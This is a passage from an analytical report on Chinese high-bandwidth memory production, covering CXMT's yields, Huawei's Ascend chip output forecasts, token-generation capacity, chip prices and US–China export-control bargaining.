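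CXMT's owners may care about more than profit. State investment funds hold well over 30% of the company, and they kept supporting it while it built up losses of RMB 36.65 billion. Alibaba owns nearly 4% and buys CXMT's ordinary memory, while its subsidiary T-Head is evaluating CXMT's HBM. These shareholders could reasonably accept lower profits from CXMT in exchange for a supply of memory for Chinese accelerators. But CXMT now has outside shareholders too, and every wafer it moves to HBM leaves less memory for Chinese phones and servers during a shortage.

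HBM would be a small part of CXMT's business even if the company succeeded at making it. Counterpoint Research estimates that CXMT's HBM revenue could reach $2 billion by 2028, which is at most 4% of the $50 billion or more in revenue that Wang and colleagues forecast for the whole company in 2026.

### Technical barriers

DRAM makers name their recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. Most of CXMT's output is equivalent to 1z, and its next process, G5, is equivalent to 1a. Zakaria considers 1z good enough for HBM up to HBM3. If CXMT's HBM3E uses 1z dies, that could explain why it performs more like HBM3, although none of the reports identify the process.

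To make smaller cells, a factory has to print finer patterns. The leading companies increasingly use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for this, but export controls prevent CXMT from buying EUV machines. Micron reached 1b without EUV by printing patterns in several passes with older machines, and used EUV for only one layer at 1c. Zakaria therefore expects CXMT to be able to reach 1b, but with more steps and lower yields. By some estimates, EUV cuts the number of process steps by 20% to 30% and raises yields by 3 to 5 percentage points.

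EUV therefore doesn't explain why CXMT struggles with HBM3 and HBM3E. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all made HBM before 1c existed, and Micron did so without EUV. CXMT's current problems have more to do with learning to run a difficult process reliably. One difficult step is making the high-κ metal gate, an improved transistor design for the circuits around the memory cells. The design helped SK Hynix make DRAM that was 33% faster and used 21% less power. The standard way of making these gates needs more heat than the memory cells can tolerate, so DRAM makers had to develop their own methods. According to some reports, CXMT's difficulties with this step have lowered its yield and slowed production. CXMT has access to most of the necessary machines, so Zakaria expects it to solve the problem with practice.

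Zakaria is also fairly optimistic about etching and deposition, the steps that cut holes and add thin layers. The Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura sell machines for making the vertical connections, and AMEC advertises one that can etch holes only 1 micrometre wide. But advertised specifications don't show how well a machine works in mass production. Zakaria estimates that Chinese toolmakers meet only about 15% of the country's needs in advanced etching and 5% to 10% in deposition. So CXMT must still depend on foreign machines for much of this work, and the Chinese alternatives may be slower or less consistent.

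The machines that currently bond HBM dies face no US export controls, so CXMT's difficulty with stacking probably comes mostly from inexperience. Inspection may be a harder problem. A misaligned layer can waste all the good dies in the stack, and if the United States adopted Grunewald and Akula's proposed controls on alignment-checking machines, CXMT would find it harder to catch such defects early.

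The base die becomes a serious obstacle with HBM4, because SK Hynix and Samsung make it with advanced processes designed for logic chips. China's SMIC has struggled to make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres with a decent yield. CXMT could instead use a DRAM process, as Micron did for its HBM4 base die, though this made Micron's product slower. Zakaria estimates that it would reduce bandwidth by about 10%. CXMT could also use a 12-nanometre base die. For HBM4E, Micron has turned to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but industry experts told Zakaria that TSMC might refuse to work with CXMT because of political tensions.

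These barriers would mainly keep CXMT from catching up with SK Hynix and Samsung later in the decade. They do not prevent it from making more HBM3E in the next year or two.

### Huawei's own design

Huawei has been developing its own HBM and will present a custom design in February 2027 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a leading conference on chip design. The conference programme lists 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, and five layers joined by hybrid bonding, which connects copper directly to copper without solder bumps. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) explains that hybrid bonding allows many more connections in the same area.

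The large number of connections could help Huawei make up for slower DRAM. A standard HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections and needs 9.6 gigabits per second on each to reach 1.23 TB/s. With 4,096 connections, 2.4 gigabits per second on each would be enough. The programme doesn't give the speed of Huawei's design, so its bandwidth is unknown.

Huawei's method has a serious yield disadvantage because it bonds whole wafers before cutting them into dies, so Huawei can't stack only the good dies. If 90% of the dies on each of five wafers work and their defects fall in random places, only 59% of the stacks will have five good layers. At the 35% front-end yield that Wang and colleagues estimated for CXMT's HBM dies, only 0.5% of the stacks would. Huawei would need either much better wafers or a way to repair or switch off faulty parts of each die. Five layers also hold less data than eight unless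 the dies are larger.

The design could still be more than a laboratory idea. According to *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026), ISSCC accepts only papers with measurements from real chips. But a few working samples would satisfy that requirement, and Huawei hasn't announced when it might mass-produce the memory. It is also unclear whether the design is related to HiZQ 2.0, the memory Huawei announced for the 950DT.

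Huawei designs chips but needs another company to make the DRAM. According to 快科技, CXMT is probably making standard HBM3E for a range of customers, while Huawei separately pursues its own custom memory. Wang and colleagues instead expect both Huawei and CXMT to have custom HBM that isn't tied to the industry standard. Both accounts can be true if CXMT makes standard stacks for Cambricon and T-Head and also supplies Huawei with DRAM. The two kinds of HBM would then compete for the same wafers, so adding their forecasts together would overstate China's supply.

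### Other memory and packaging companies

YMTC is China's main maker of flash memory and an expert in wafer bonding. Samsung and SK Hynix have recently licensed its Xtacking technology for their own flash memory, according to South Korean media reports that 林 cites. The Chinese government is now drafting export controls on the technology. YMTC's experience could be useful for stacking DRAM, but bonding flash wafers differs from making HBM. Nomura expects YMTC's capacity to grow from about 200,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 to 500,000 in 2031, and most of that will presumably be flash.

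Much less information is available about the smaller companies that might contribute. XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan with close ties to YMTC, has experience with wafer bonding. Fujian Jinhua and Shenzhen-based Swaysure work on DRAM. None of the three has publicly shown that it makes HBM in large quantities. 快科技 expects other Chinese memory companies to reveal their own designs in 2027, but doesn't name the companies.

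CXMT has several packaging partners. Tongfu Microelectronics, one of China's largest packaging companies, has worked closely with it for some time. Two others, Peyton and Xinfeng, have plants next to CXMT's factory in Hefei, and Xinfeng gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT. Wang and colleagues consider packaging a more manageable problem than making the DRAM, partly because these companies face fewer export controls.

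### How quickly China could catch up

Some analysts think the equipment controls could eventually help CXMT. Without EUV, the company has a strong reason to try designs that need less precise lithography. It will present one such design, a 32-gigabit DDR5 chip with upright transistors and two or more wafers bonded together, at the same ISSCC meeting as Huawei. Upright transistors allow smaller cells without making every feature narrower. Shah, a vice president at Counterpoint Research, argues that CXMT could leap ahead with this approach because its rivals will delay such changes to get more use out of the equipment they already own.

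SK Hynix will also present a DDR5 chip with vertical transistors at the same conference. It makes the memory cells on one wafer and the surrounding circuits on another, then bonds the two wafers. If CXMT can do the same, it could make its metal gates without exposing the memory cells to damaging heat, which would help with one of its current problems. But neither company's chip is HBM, and both companies would still have to turn their designs into products with a good yield.

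The case for faster near-term growth is based on government support. State investors have funded CXMT through almost a decade of losses, and chip designers are willing to buy expensive HBM from a new supplier. If CXMT reached a 60% yield in 2027, it would get 1.5 times as many stacks from each wafer as at 40%, without new DRAM-making machines.

A more pessimistic view is that CXMT's yields will improve slowly and that it will keep using most of its wafers for ordinary DRAM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity in 2028. If its yield were still 40% and its rivals' 70%, it would make only about 7% of the world's usable HBM, even if its wafers each held as much memory as theirs. Morgan Stanley has the highest estimate of CXMT's yield, but still expects more than 80% of the AI chips that China ships in 2027 to lack domestic HBM3E.

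## Estimates of how many chips and tokens the supply supports

Forecasts of Chinese chip production start with the number of wafers that CXMT sets aside for HBM and multiply that number by yields and shares. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips, of which only 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

### From wafers to accelerators

The calculation behind such a number is

accelerators = (W × d × y × s × p) / (n × k)

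where W is the number of wafers, d the number of dies on each, y the share of dies that end up in working stacks, s the chip designer's share of those stacks, p the packaging yield, n the number of dies per stack and k the number of stacks per accelerator.

Here is a rough version for the 96 GB Ascend 950DT in 2026:

1. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be using 30,000 wafers per month for HBM by the end of 2026. At that rate all year, it would process 360,000.
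2. Epoch AI treats the 30,000 as a rate that CXMT reaches only in December, and allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip. These two adjustments cut its estimate by a factor of four, which is equivalent to about 90,000 wafers.
3. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 580 dies of 110 square millimetres. At eight dies per stack and a 25% yield, each wafer gives 18 stacks, for a total of 1.6 million.
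4. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM. It also gives Huawei everything from XMC, which it models as making a tenth as much as CXMT. Together these come to 1.4 million stacks.
5. If 80% of chips survive packaging, 1.1 million stacks end up in working chips. At four per chip, that is about 280,000 chips.

Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 is a little lower and corresponds to a yield of about 22% in this version of the calculation. CXMT's dies may also be larger than 110 square millimetres, because each has to hold 3 GB and CXMT uses an older process than its rivals.

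Timing affects these estimates more than any of the yields do. Wafers that CXMT starts after July 2026 become chips in 2027, so most of the growth in its HBM capacity during 2026 won't add to supply that year but should add substantially to supply the next. If capacity rises linearly between SemiAnalysis's year-end figures, chips finished in 2027 would use about 385,000 wafers. Even with no improvement in yield, that would be enough for Huawei to build about 1.1 million 950DTs.

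Morgan Stanley seems to expect a slower increase. It forecasts that fewer than a fifth of China's AI chips will carry domestic HBM3E in 2027. At that share, 1.1 million 950DTs with that memory would imply total Chinese shipments of more than 5.5 million AI chips.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI adds up four supplies of memory, each matched to the chip that can use it:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory | Combined bandwidth, million TB/s |
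|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory, probably not HBM | 1.20 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 1.38 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | CXMT and XMC | 0.96 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 0.32 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 3.86 |

Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match supports the estimate somewhat, but the two figures may not be independent, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a reported Huawei plan for 750,000 950PRs.

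Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025, so its output nearly doubled from 2025 to 2026. If the 2025 chips were 610,000 910Cs and 190,000 910Bs, they contained about 90 million GB of HBM, slightly more than the roughly 86 million GB in the 2026 chips. On these figures, all of the growth came from a chip that probably has no HBM, as one would expect if HBM was the scarce part.

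The estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory now looks too high. CXMT reportedly began mass-producing suitable memory only in November, too late for nearly all of it to reach finished chips by the end of the year. Many of these chips will probably arrive in 2027.

The estimate of 430,000 910Cs depends on the stockpile calculation, in which small errors have large effects. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in late August that Huawei had no more 910Cs to sell. This is consistent with Huawei being unable to replace the memory it uses in the chip, although strong demand alone could also explain it.

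### Earlier forecasts

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At eight stacks per chip, 2 million stacks would supply the lower number if none were lost in packaging.

Grunewald and Akula published a much higher estimate in February 2026. They expected Chinese companies to make about 7 million "dies", mostly HBM3, and said this was enough for about 600,000 AI chips, assuming eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield. The arithmetic works only if "dies" means stacks, because 7 million divided by eight, times 70%, is 612,500. Seven million individual DRAM dies would make at most 875,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 chips at the same yield.

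The next table converts each forecast into the same units, assuming that 80% of chips survive packaging and that all stacks go into one type of chip.

| Forecast | Chinese stacks in 2026 | 910Cs they could supply | 950DTs they could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2 million | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Grunewald and Akula, read as stacks | 7 million | 700,000 | 1.4 million |
| Grunewald and Akula, read as dies | 0.9 million | 90,000 | 175,000 |
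| Epoch AI (implied) | about 1.5 million | 155,000 | 310,000 |

Seven million stacks was almost certainly too many. At 18 stacks per wafer, CXMT would have needed about 390,000 wafers, more than it could process in a full year at the rate SemiAnalysis expects it to reach only in December. Grunewald and Akula wrote "7 million dies" but must have meant stacks, although 7 million dies is closer to the later estimates. They described their numbers as highly uncertain.

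Patel and colleagues came much closer on Chinese HBM. They also thought CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026, which it did just before the end of the year. Their estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 chips is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 partly by luck. They assumed eight stacks per chip, while the 950DT uses four, so Epoch AI gets a similar number of chips from fewer stacks.

Patel and colleagues were wrong about Huawei's total. They predicted that without smuggling China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, and that Huawei couldn't reach even 1 million without more foreign HBM. The stockpile seems to have lasted longer than they expected, which explains part of the difference. The 950PR, which Huawei announced ten days after they published, explains more of it. They had considered slower memory such as LPDDR but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models or large-scale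 inference.

Their prediction fits Epoch AI's figures better if only chips with HBM are counted. The number of those chips falls from 800,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026, even with smuggling.

They also underestimated CXMT's growth in ordinary DRAM, expecting about 257,000 wafers per month in 2026 and 490,000 in 2030. By June 2026, Wang and colleagues, at the same firm, expected 350,000 at the end of 2026 and 500,000 by the end of 2028. Forecasts of Chinese memory production have been too low before, which is a reason not to treat the current ones as upper limits.

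### Computation, bandwidth and the gap with Nvidia

Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in the same year equal 23 million. Huawei therefore makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or up to 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty.

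Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. One 950DT has half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but 1.2 times its bandwidth. All 1.5 million Ascends together have as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of the Nvidia total that Epoch AI's figures imply.

Epoch AI's projections to 2028 leave out the stockpile, smuggling and chips without HBM. They show what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone:

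| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output by computation, H100-equivalents | about 0.12 million | just under 1 million |
| As a share of Nvidia's | about 0.5% | about 1% |
| Huawei's output by bandwidth, H100-equivalents | 0.3 million | 2.8 million |
| As a share of Nvidia's | 1.4% | 3.2% |

Epoch AI explains the gap as a product of two ratios:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in output per GB of HBM

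In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computation from each gigabyte, so it has nearly 200 times as much computation in total. It has only 71 times as much memory bandwidth, because Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte.

By 2028, the gap in usable HBM shrinks to 11 times as CXMT expands. But Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times for computation and 2.9 times for bandwidth, mostly because it moves to a much more powerful chip, the Rubin Ultra. The total gap becomes about 100 times for computation and 32 times for bandwidth.

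Epoch AI assumes in its projection that HBM will still limit Huawei's production in 2028, so if Huawei had twice as much HBM that year, it could make about twice as many chips. Epoch AI also concludes that Huawei's constraint begins to shift from HBM towards the performance of its chips, which reasonably describes why Huawei would still trail Nvidia in 2028. For Chinese inference, the eightfold or ninefold growth in Huawei's domestic supply matters more than its position relative to Nvidia.

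The projections depend on what Nvidia does. Reported designs for the Rubin Ultra range from 192 GB of memory to 1 TB, and Epoch AI uses 256 GB. It finds that the gap in computation stays above 20-fold even at the ends of its uncertainty range.

Epoch AI also estimates that smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to roughly 11 million H100-equivalents, still only about 11% of Nvidia's. It calls smuggling on that scale implausible and puts the cost at over $40 billion, assuming $15 per gigabyte. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted for HBM3E, the same memory would cost around $300 billion to $450 billion.

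Forecasts for 2030 are much rougher. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China starts 2 million DRAM wafers per month and uses 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Other estimates put China's DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers per month, which would reduce Huawei's output to about 8 to 13 million a year.

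The 2030 figure depends on better chips as well as more wafers. It assumes a future Ascend with 384 GB of HBM and eight times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of the 950, but nobody has published specifications for that chip. Huawei's roadmap lists the Ascend 970 for late 2028 with 14.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks Chinese memory makers would need something between HBM3E and HBM4 to reach that speed. Because of the obstacles to advanced HBM that Zakaria describes, China could have plenty of stacks in 2030 but much less bandwidth per stack than its competitors.

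### Whether logic dies or packaging run out first

Epoch AI's projections assume that HBM is the binding constraint. According to a footnote, they are upper bounds if logic dies or packaging run out first. The assumption therefore needs separate support, most of which comes from SemiAnalysis.

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC, which makes the Ascend's logic dies, could process 45,000 wafers per month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, but thought Huawei would build only 805,000 Ascends. On those numbers, Huawei would not have enough memory to use all its logic dies.

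How many wafers the 2026 chips needed depends on yield. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI supposes that 70% of the dies for a small Huawei phone chip work. At the same defect rate, about 35% of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and only 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies. Each chip needs two. After allowing for the edges of the wafer, one wafer gives about 25 pairs for the 950 but only 7 for the 910C. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller.

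With an 80% packaging yield, the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 4,400 wafers per month. If SMIC also made the dies for all the 910Cs, they would take another 6,300. The total is 18% of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026. If SMIC had twice as many defects, the 950s alone would need about a fifth of that capacity. Logic dies look plentiful unless SMIC's capacity or yield is far below these estimates, or SMIC reserves nearly all of its wafers for phone chips and other customers.

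These estimates are uncertain because the capacity figures come from one firm and the 70% phone-chip yield is only an illustration. SMIC also makes the 950 on a newer process, which may have more defects. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers per month could produce millions of Ascend dies per month, which can't be right, because that many wafers would hold only about 1.6 million 910C dies even if every die worked. Millions per year is much more believable.

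They also claim that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. At the 18% die yield above, that many would take around 73,000 wafers per month, more than SMIC's entire estimated capacity. Five million of the smaller 950s would take about 21,000. More HBM would therefore let Huawei make several times as many decode chips before it ran short of logic.

Packaging is harder to assess because no comparable estimates of capacity exist. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience, and the United States leaves many of the tools unrestricted. But Huawei's plans will make packaging more difficult. Huawei wants to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970 while SMIC's transistor density rises by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. One bad part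 can then ruin a more expensive package. Packaging could plausibly become the tighter limit around 2028.

Epoch AI projects that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba build more accelerators of their own. This competition limits Huawei's output but doesn't reduce China's total, because HBM that goes to the other companies is still used to generate tokens in China. Forecasts of Huawei's output therefore understate the national total, and by more each year.

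The behaviour of Huawei and its rivals supports the memory explanation. According to Stan, Huawei has reportedly asked customers to find their own HBM, which would be pointless if Huawei had no logic dies to attach it to. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies raised their prices. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing Reuters, attributed the increases to the soaring cost of HBM.

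The 950PR is the best evidence against HBM supply being the limit. If it really contains no HBM, something else must limit Huawei to 750,000 of them, such as the supply of logic dies, packaging or LPDDR, or demand for prefill chips. HBM is therefore probably the binding constraint on Huawei's decode chips in 2026, but not on the other half of its output. If customers started using 950PRs for decode as well, the constraint would weaken further.

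### Tokens per day

Token output can be estimated by assuming that the 750,000 Ascends with HBM in Epoch AI's estimate only decode, around the clock, while the 950PRs handle prefill. The decode chips have a combined memory bandwidth of 2.66 million TB/s, equal to that of 830,000 910Cs or 553,000 of Nvidia's H20s.

The number of tokens the chips generate depends on the model and the context length. For two of the models below, the estimates are best cases calculated with the arithmetic from earlier sections. The estimates for the other two are based on speeds measured on Huawei's CloudMatrix and Ant Group's H20s, scaled in proportion to bandwidth.

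| Model | Basis | Context, tokens | Output per day, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 70B | Best case | 4,096 | 144 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | Best case | 131,072 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Measured on CloudMatrix | about 4,000 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Measured on H20s | 4K | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Measured on H20s | 64K | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Measured on H20s | 1M | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Best case | 131,072 | 1,400 |

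The same chips can produce 4.5 trillion or 1,400 trillion tokens per day at the same context length, depending on the model's design. This difference of about 300 times is far larger than any plausible error in the estimates of HBM supply, including the uncertainty over whether CXMT's yield is 25% or 40%.

The highest figure is unrealistic because it would require more than 200 million long requests running at once, in a country where a little over 700 million people use generative AI, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). The V4-Pro rows are the most useful guide to what serving a large, current model would require. Their figures may be too high for Huawei's chips, because Nvidia's software is better, or too low at short contexts, where slow arithmetic limited the H20s.

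Chinese institutions disagree about how many tokens the country uses. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research body, reported about 500 trillion per day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), about an industry ministry plan, uses the same figure, and 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) repeated it in November, citing state television. But the industry ministry's own CCID institute put June usage at just over 175 trillion per day, IT之家 reports.

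The lower count fits the earlier figures better. CAICT's growth rate implies about 125 trillion tokens per day in December 2025, and *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (Jiang, 2026) gives more than 140 trillion for March. A rise to 175 trillion by June would continue that trend, while 500 trillion would mean that use more than tripled in three months. That could have happened if coding agents spread quickly, or the institutions may count different services. *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (CGTN, 2026) gives a forecast for the year that averages 274 trillion per day, which is between the two June counts.

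These counts probably include both input and output tokens. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) describes the 500 trillion as a measure of total model processing, and says agents add to demand by repeatedly processing their context. On the day for which DeepSeek published traffic data, 22% of tokens were output. At that ratio, China's models would generate about 108 trillion output tokens per day on the higher count and 38 trillion on the lower one.

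Ascend chips with HBM from 2026 could supply all of that output if every request were short and went to a model like DeepSeek-R1. With V4-Pro and 64,000-token contexts, they could supply about a quarter of it on the higher count and three-quarters on the lower one. With an old, dense model and long contexts, they could supply 4% on the higher count and 12% on the lower one.

Prefill capacity looks less constrained. On the higher count, input would make up about 392 trillion tokens per day, or 171 trillion after removing the 56% that DeepSeek found in stored caches. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 950PR has about two-thirds of a 910C's arithmetic speed. If the CloudMatrix result is scaled down by that ratio, 750,000 of the 950PR chips could process about 230 trillion tokens per day.

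These estimates assume that every chip runs inference around the clock. In practice, services need spare capacity for busy hours, and companies also use these chips for training. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) gives a utilisation rate of 71.4% for China's computing facilities, though this covers all facilities, not just AI servers. At that rate, the V4-Pro figure for 64,000-token contexts would fall from 29 trillion to about 20 trillion.

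New Ascends are only part of China's AI computing power. Xinhua reports that the country had 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026 (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as such totals often do, it equals about 2.2 million H100s. Huawei's whole output for 2026 would add 40% to that. A shortage of HBM slows the growth of this stock, but the chips already installed can still run, and software can increase how much work they do. 第一财经 reports that separating prefill from decode allowed Moonshot's Mooncake system to handle 75% more requests on the same hardware.

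The supply would be much smaller without the stockpile and smuggling. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM have 36% of the decode bandwidth in this calculation and could produce only about 10 trillion V4-Pro tokens per day at 64,000 tokens of context. If CXMT's production grows as slowly as Morgan Stanley expects, the number of new decode chips could fall in 2027, while agents are increasing demand.

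### What the supply means for holders of model weights

A developer may train a frontier model, download one that another company has released, or steal one. In each case, the developer needs enough accelerators to hold the weights and run the model. How difficult this is depends on the number of users.

Producing all of China's estimated output with V4-Pro at short contexts would take about 850,000 of 2026's HBM-equipped Ascend chips on the lower count, and 2.4 million on the higher one. A company that obtained a better model than its competitors couldn't quickly offer it to hundreds of millions of people without taking chips from other services.

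A small group of users needs far less. Ant Group ran V4-Pro on a single server with eight H20s. Ten thousand 950DTs would be just over 1% of the Ascends with HBM in Epoch AI's estimate. Based on the speeds Ant Group measured, adjusted for bandwidth, those chips could run about 320,000 requests at once, each with 64,000 tokens of context and a speed of roughly 16 tokens per second. Even if Huawei's software were only a third as efficient, they could run more than 100,000 agents in parallel. HBM controls can't be relied on to stop a government or a large company from using stolen weights for hacking, research or weapons work, because these uses could be valuable even with a tiny share of the national supply.

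Stolen weights might be more expensive to run than Chinese ones of similar ability. If the stolen model lacked small caches like DeepSeek's, the thief would have to retrain it or compress its caches and lose some quality. Getting it to work on Ascend chips would take further effort, as it did for Yu even with public models.

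## Prices, imports and service limits as signs of scarcity

If Chinese companies are short of HBM, they should be paying more for chips that contain it, rationing access to their models and importing whatever foreign accelerators they can get. Chip prices have risen, and DeepSeek now charges extra at busy times. But China's government has kept out Nvidia chips, reportedly hundreds of thousands of them, that have more HBM bandwidth than any chip Huawei makes.

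### Prices of Chinese chips

In September 2026, Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT chip, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, depending on the contract, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its next chip, the 690, by 20% to 30%, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised prices by similar amounts. Reuters' anonymous sources blamed the cost of HBM.

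观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* reports that Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper it had published nothing about a price rise and couldn't predict future prices. This statement isn't quite a denial, because Reuters was describing private quotes.

The 950DT's price rose by between $6,000 and $12,000 per chip, or roughly $1,600 to $3,100 for each of its four stacks. HBM costs would explain an increase of about that size, since the Shenzhen broker's price for a stack rose by over $3,000 in a year. Huawei could probably make a profit at $37,000 per chip even if it paid $4,000 per stack. That looked doubtful at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumed.

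The older chips fit less well:

| Chip | Price in early 2026 | Price in September 2026 | Increase | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan | over 110,000 yuan | 22% | 128 GB of HBM |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan | over 80,000 yuan | 33% | 128 GB, probably not HBM |

Both prices rose by about 20,000 yuan, or $23 per gigabyte of memory. If HBM costs were the only cause, the 950PR's price should have risen much less than the 910C's. Huawei also bought most of the 910C's memory before the ban, so that memory didn't become more expensive for Huawei in 2026. Huawei probably raised both prices partly because customers wanted more accelerators than it could supply. Scarce HBM could still be the underlying reason, since a customer who can't get a 950DT may settle for a 950PR. But a general shortage of accelerators would have the same effect.

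ByteDance has turned to smaller suppliers. One of Reuters's sources said Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year and handed over some it had set aside for its own use. Iluvatar must have found memory for these chips, so the shortage hasn't stopped smaller companies from expanding.

### The worldwide memory shortage

Memory has become expensive everywhere. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) reports that memory costs have risen five- to sevenfold since early 2025, as manufacturers switched production to memory for AI servers. In July, the research firm TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise another 13% to 18% in one quarter, according to China Daily's *Chinese memory chip stocks surge* (2026). Micron's chief executive expects the shortage to last beyond 2027 because new factories take so long to build, 观察者网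 reports.

Some of Nvidia's largest customers will also pay over 15% more for many servers shipped from early 2027 because of memory costs, according to *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026). Export controls can't explain that rise, so some of Huawei's 20% to 50% price increase must come from the same worldwide memory shortage.

The gap between prices inside and outside China is a better measure of the controls' effect. Reuters reports that HBM on the Chinese grey market sells for several times its price elsewhere. A worldwide shortage would raise prices both inside and outside China. Part of the premium compensates smugglers for their risk, but Chinese chipmakers wouldn't pay it if they could buy enough memory legally. The gap is therefore the best price evidence that China has an HBM shortage of its own.

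The two shortages also reinforce each other. While DRAM prices are high, CXMT has a reason to keep most of its wafers for ordinary memory. If the worldwide shortage eased, foreign stacks would become cheaper and CXMT would lose less by making HBM, even if the US rules stayed the same.

### HBM in trade talks

In August 2025, China asked the United States to relax chip export controls as part of a trade deal, arguing that they made it harder for Chinese companies to make their own AI chips, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). SemiAnalysis understood this as a request about HBM, not TSMC or lithography. An insider told the Financial Times that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC".

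This is fairly good evidence of what Beijing thought its chipmakers lacked at the time, because a government that can win only a few concessions has a reason to ask for the scarcest input. But Beijing may also have asked for HBM because it thought Washington was more likely to agree. The HBM controls were less than a year old, while Washington had defended its lithography limits for much longer. The request also came before Huawei announced the 950PR and before CXMT began making HBM3E.

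Washington offered finished chips instead. After a summit with Xi Jinping later in 2025, Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. This gave China some HBM, but in a form Huawei couldn't use in its own chips.

Public bargaining since then has mostly concerned finished chips and data centres. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the United States issued its new rule on foreign data centres. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promised "necessary measures" in response. China also had leverage, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end that month. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) says the two sides pledged more cooperation on AI and have until 10 January to extend their trade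 truce.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

The US rule on HBM doesn't cover memory packaged with a processor, so each licensed H200 legally brings 141 GB of HBM3E into China. Its memory bandwidth is 4.8 TB/s, compared with 4 TB/s for the 950DT. The United States has approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

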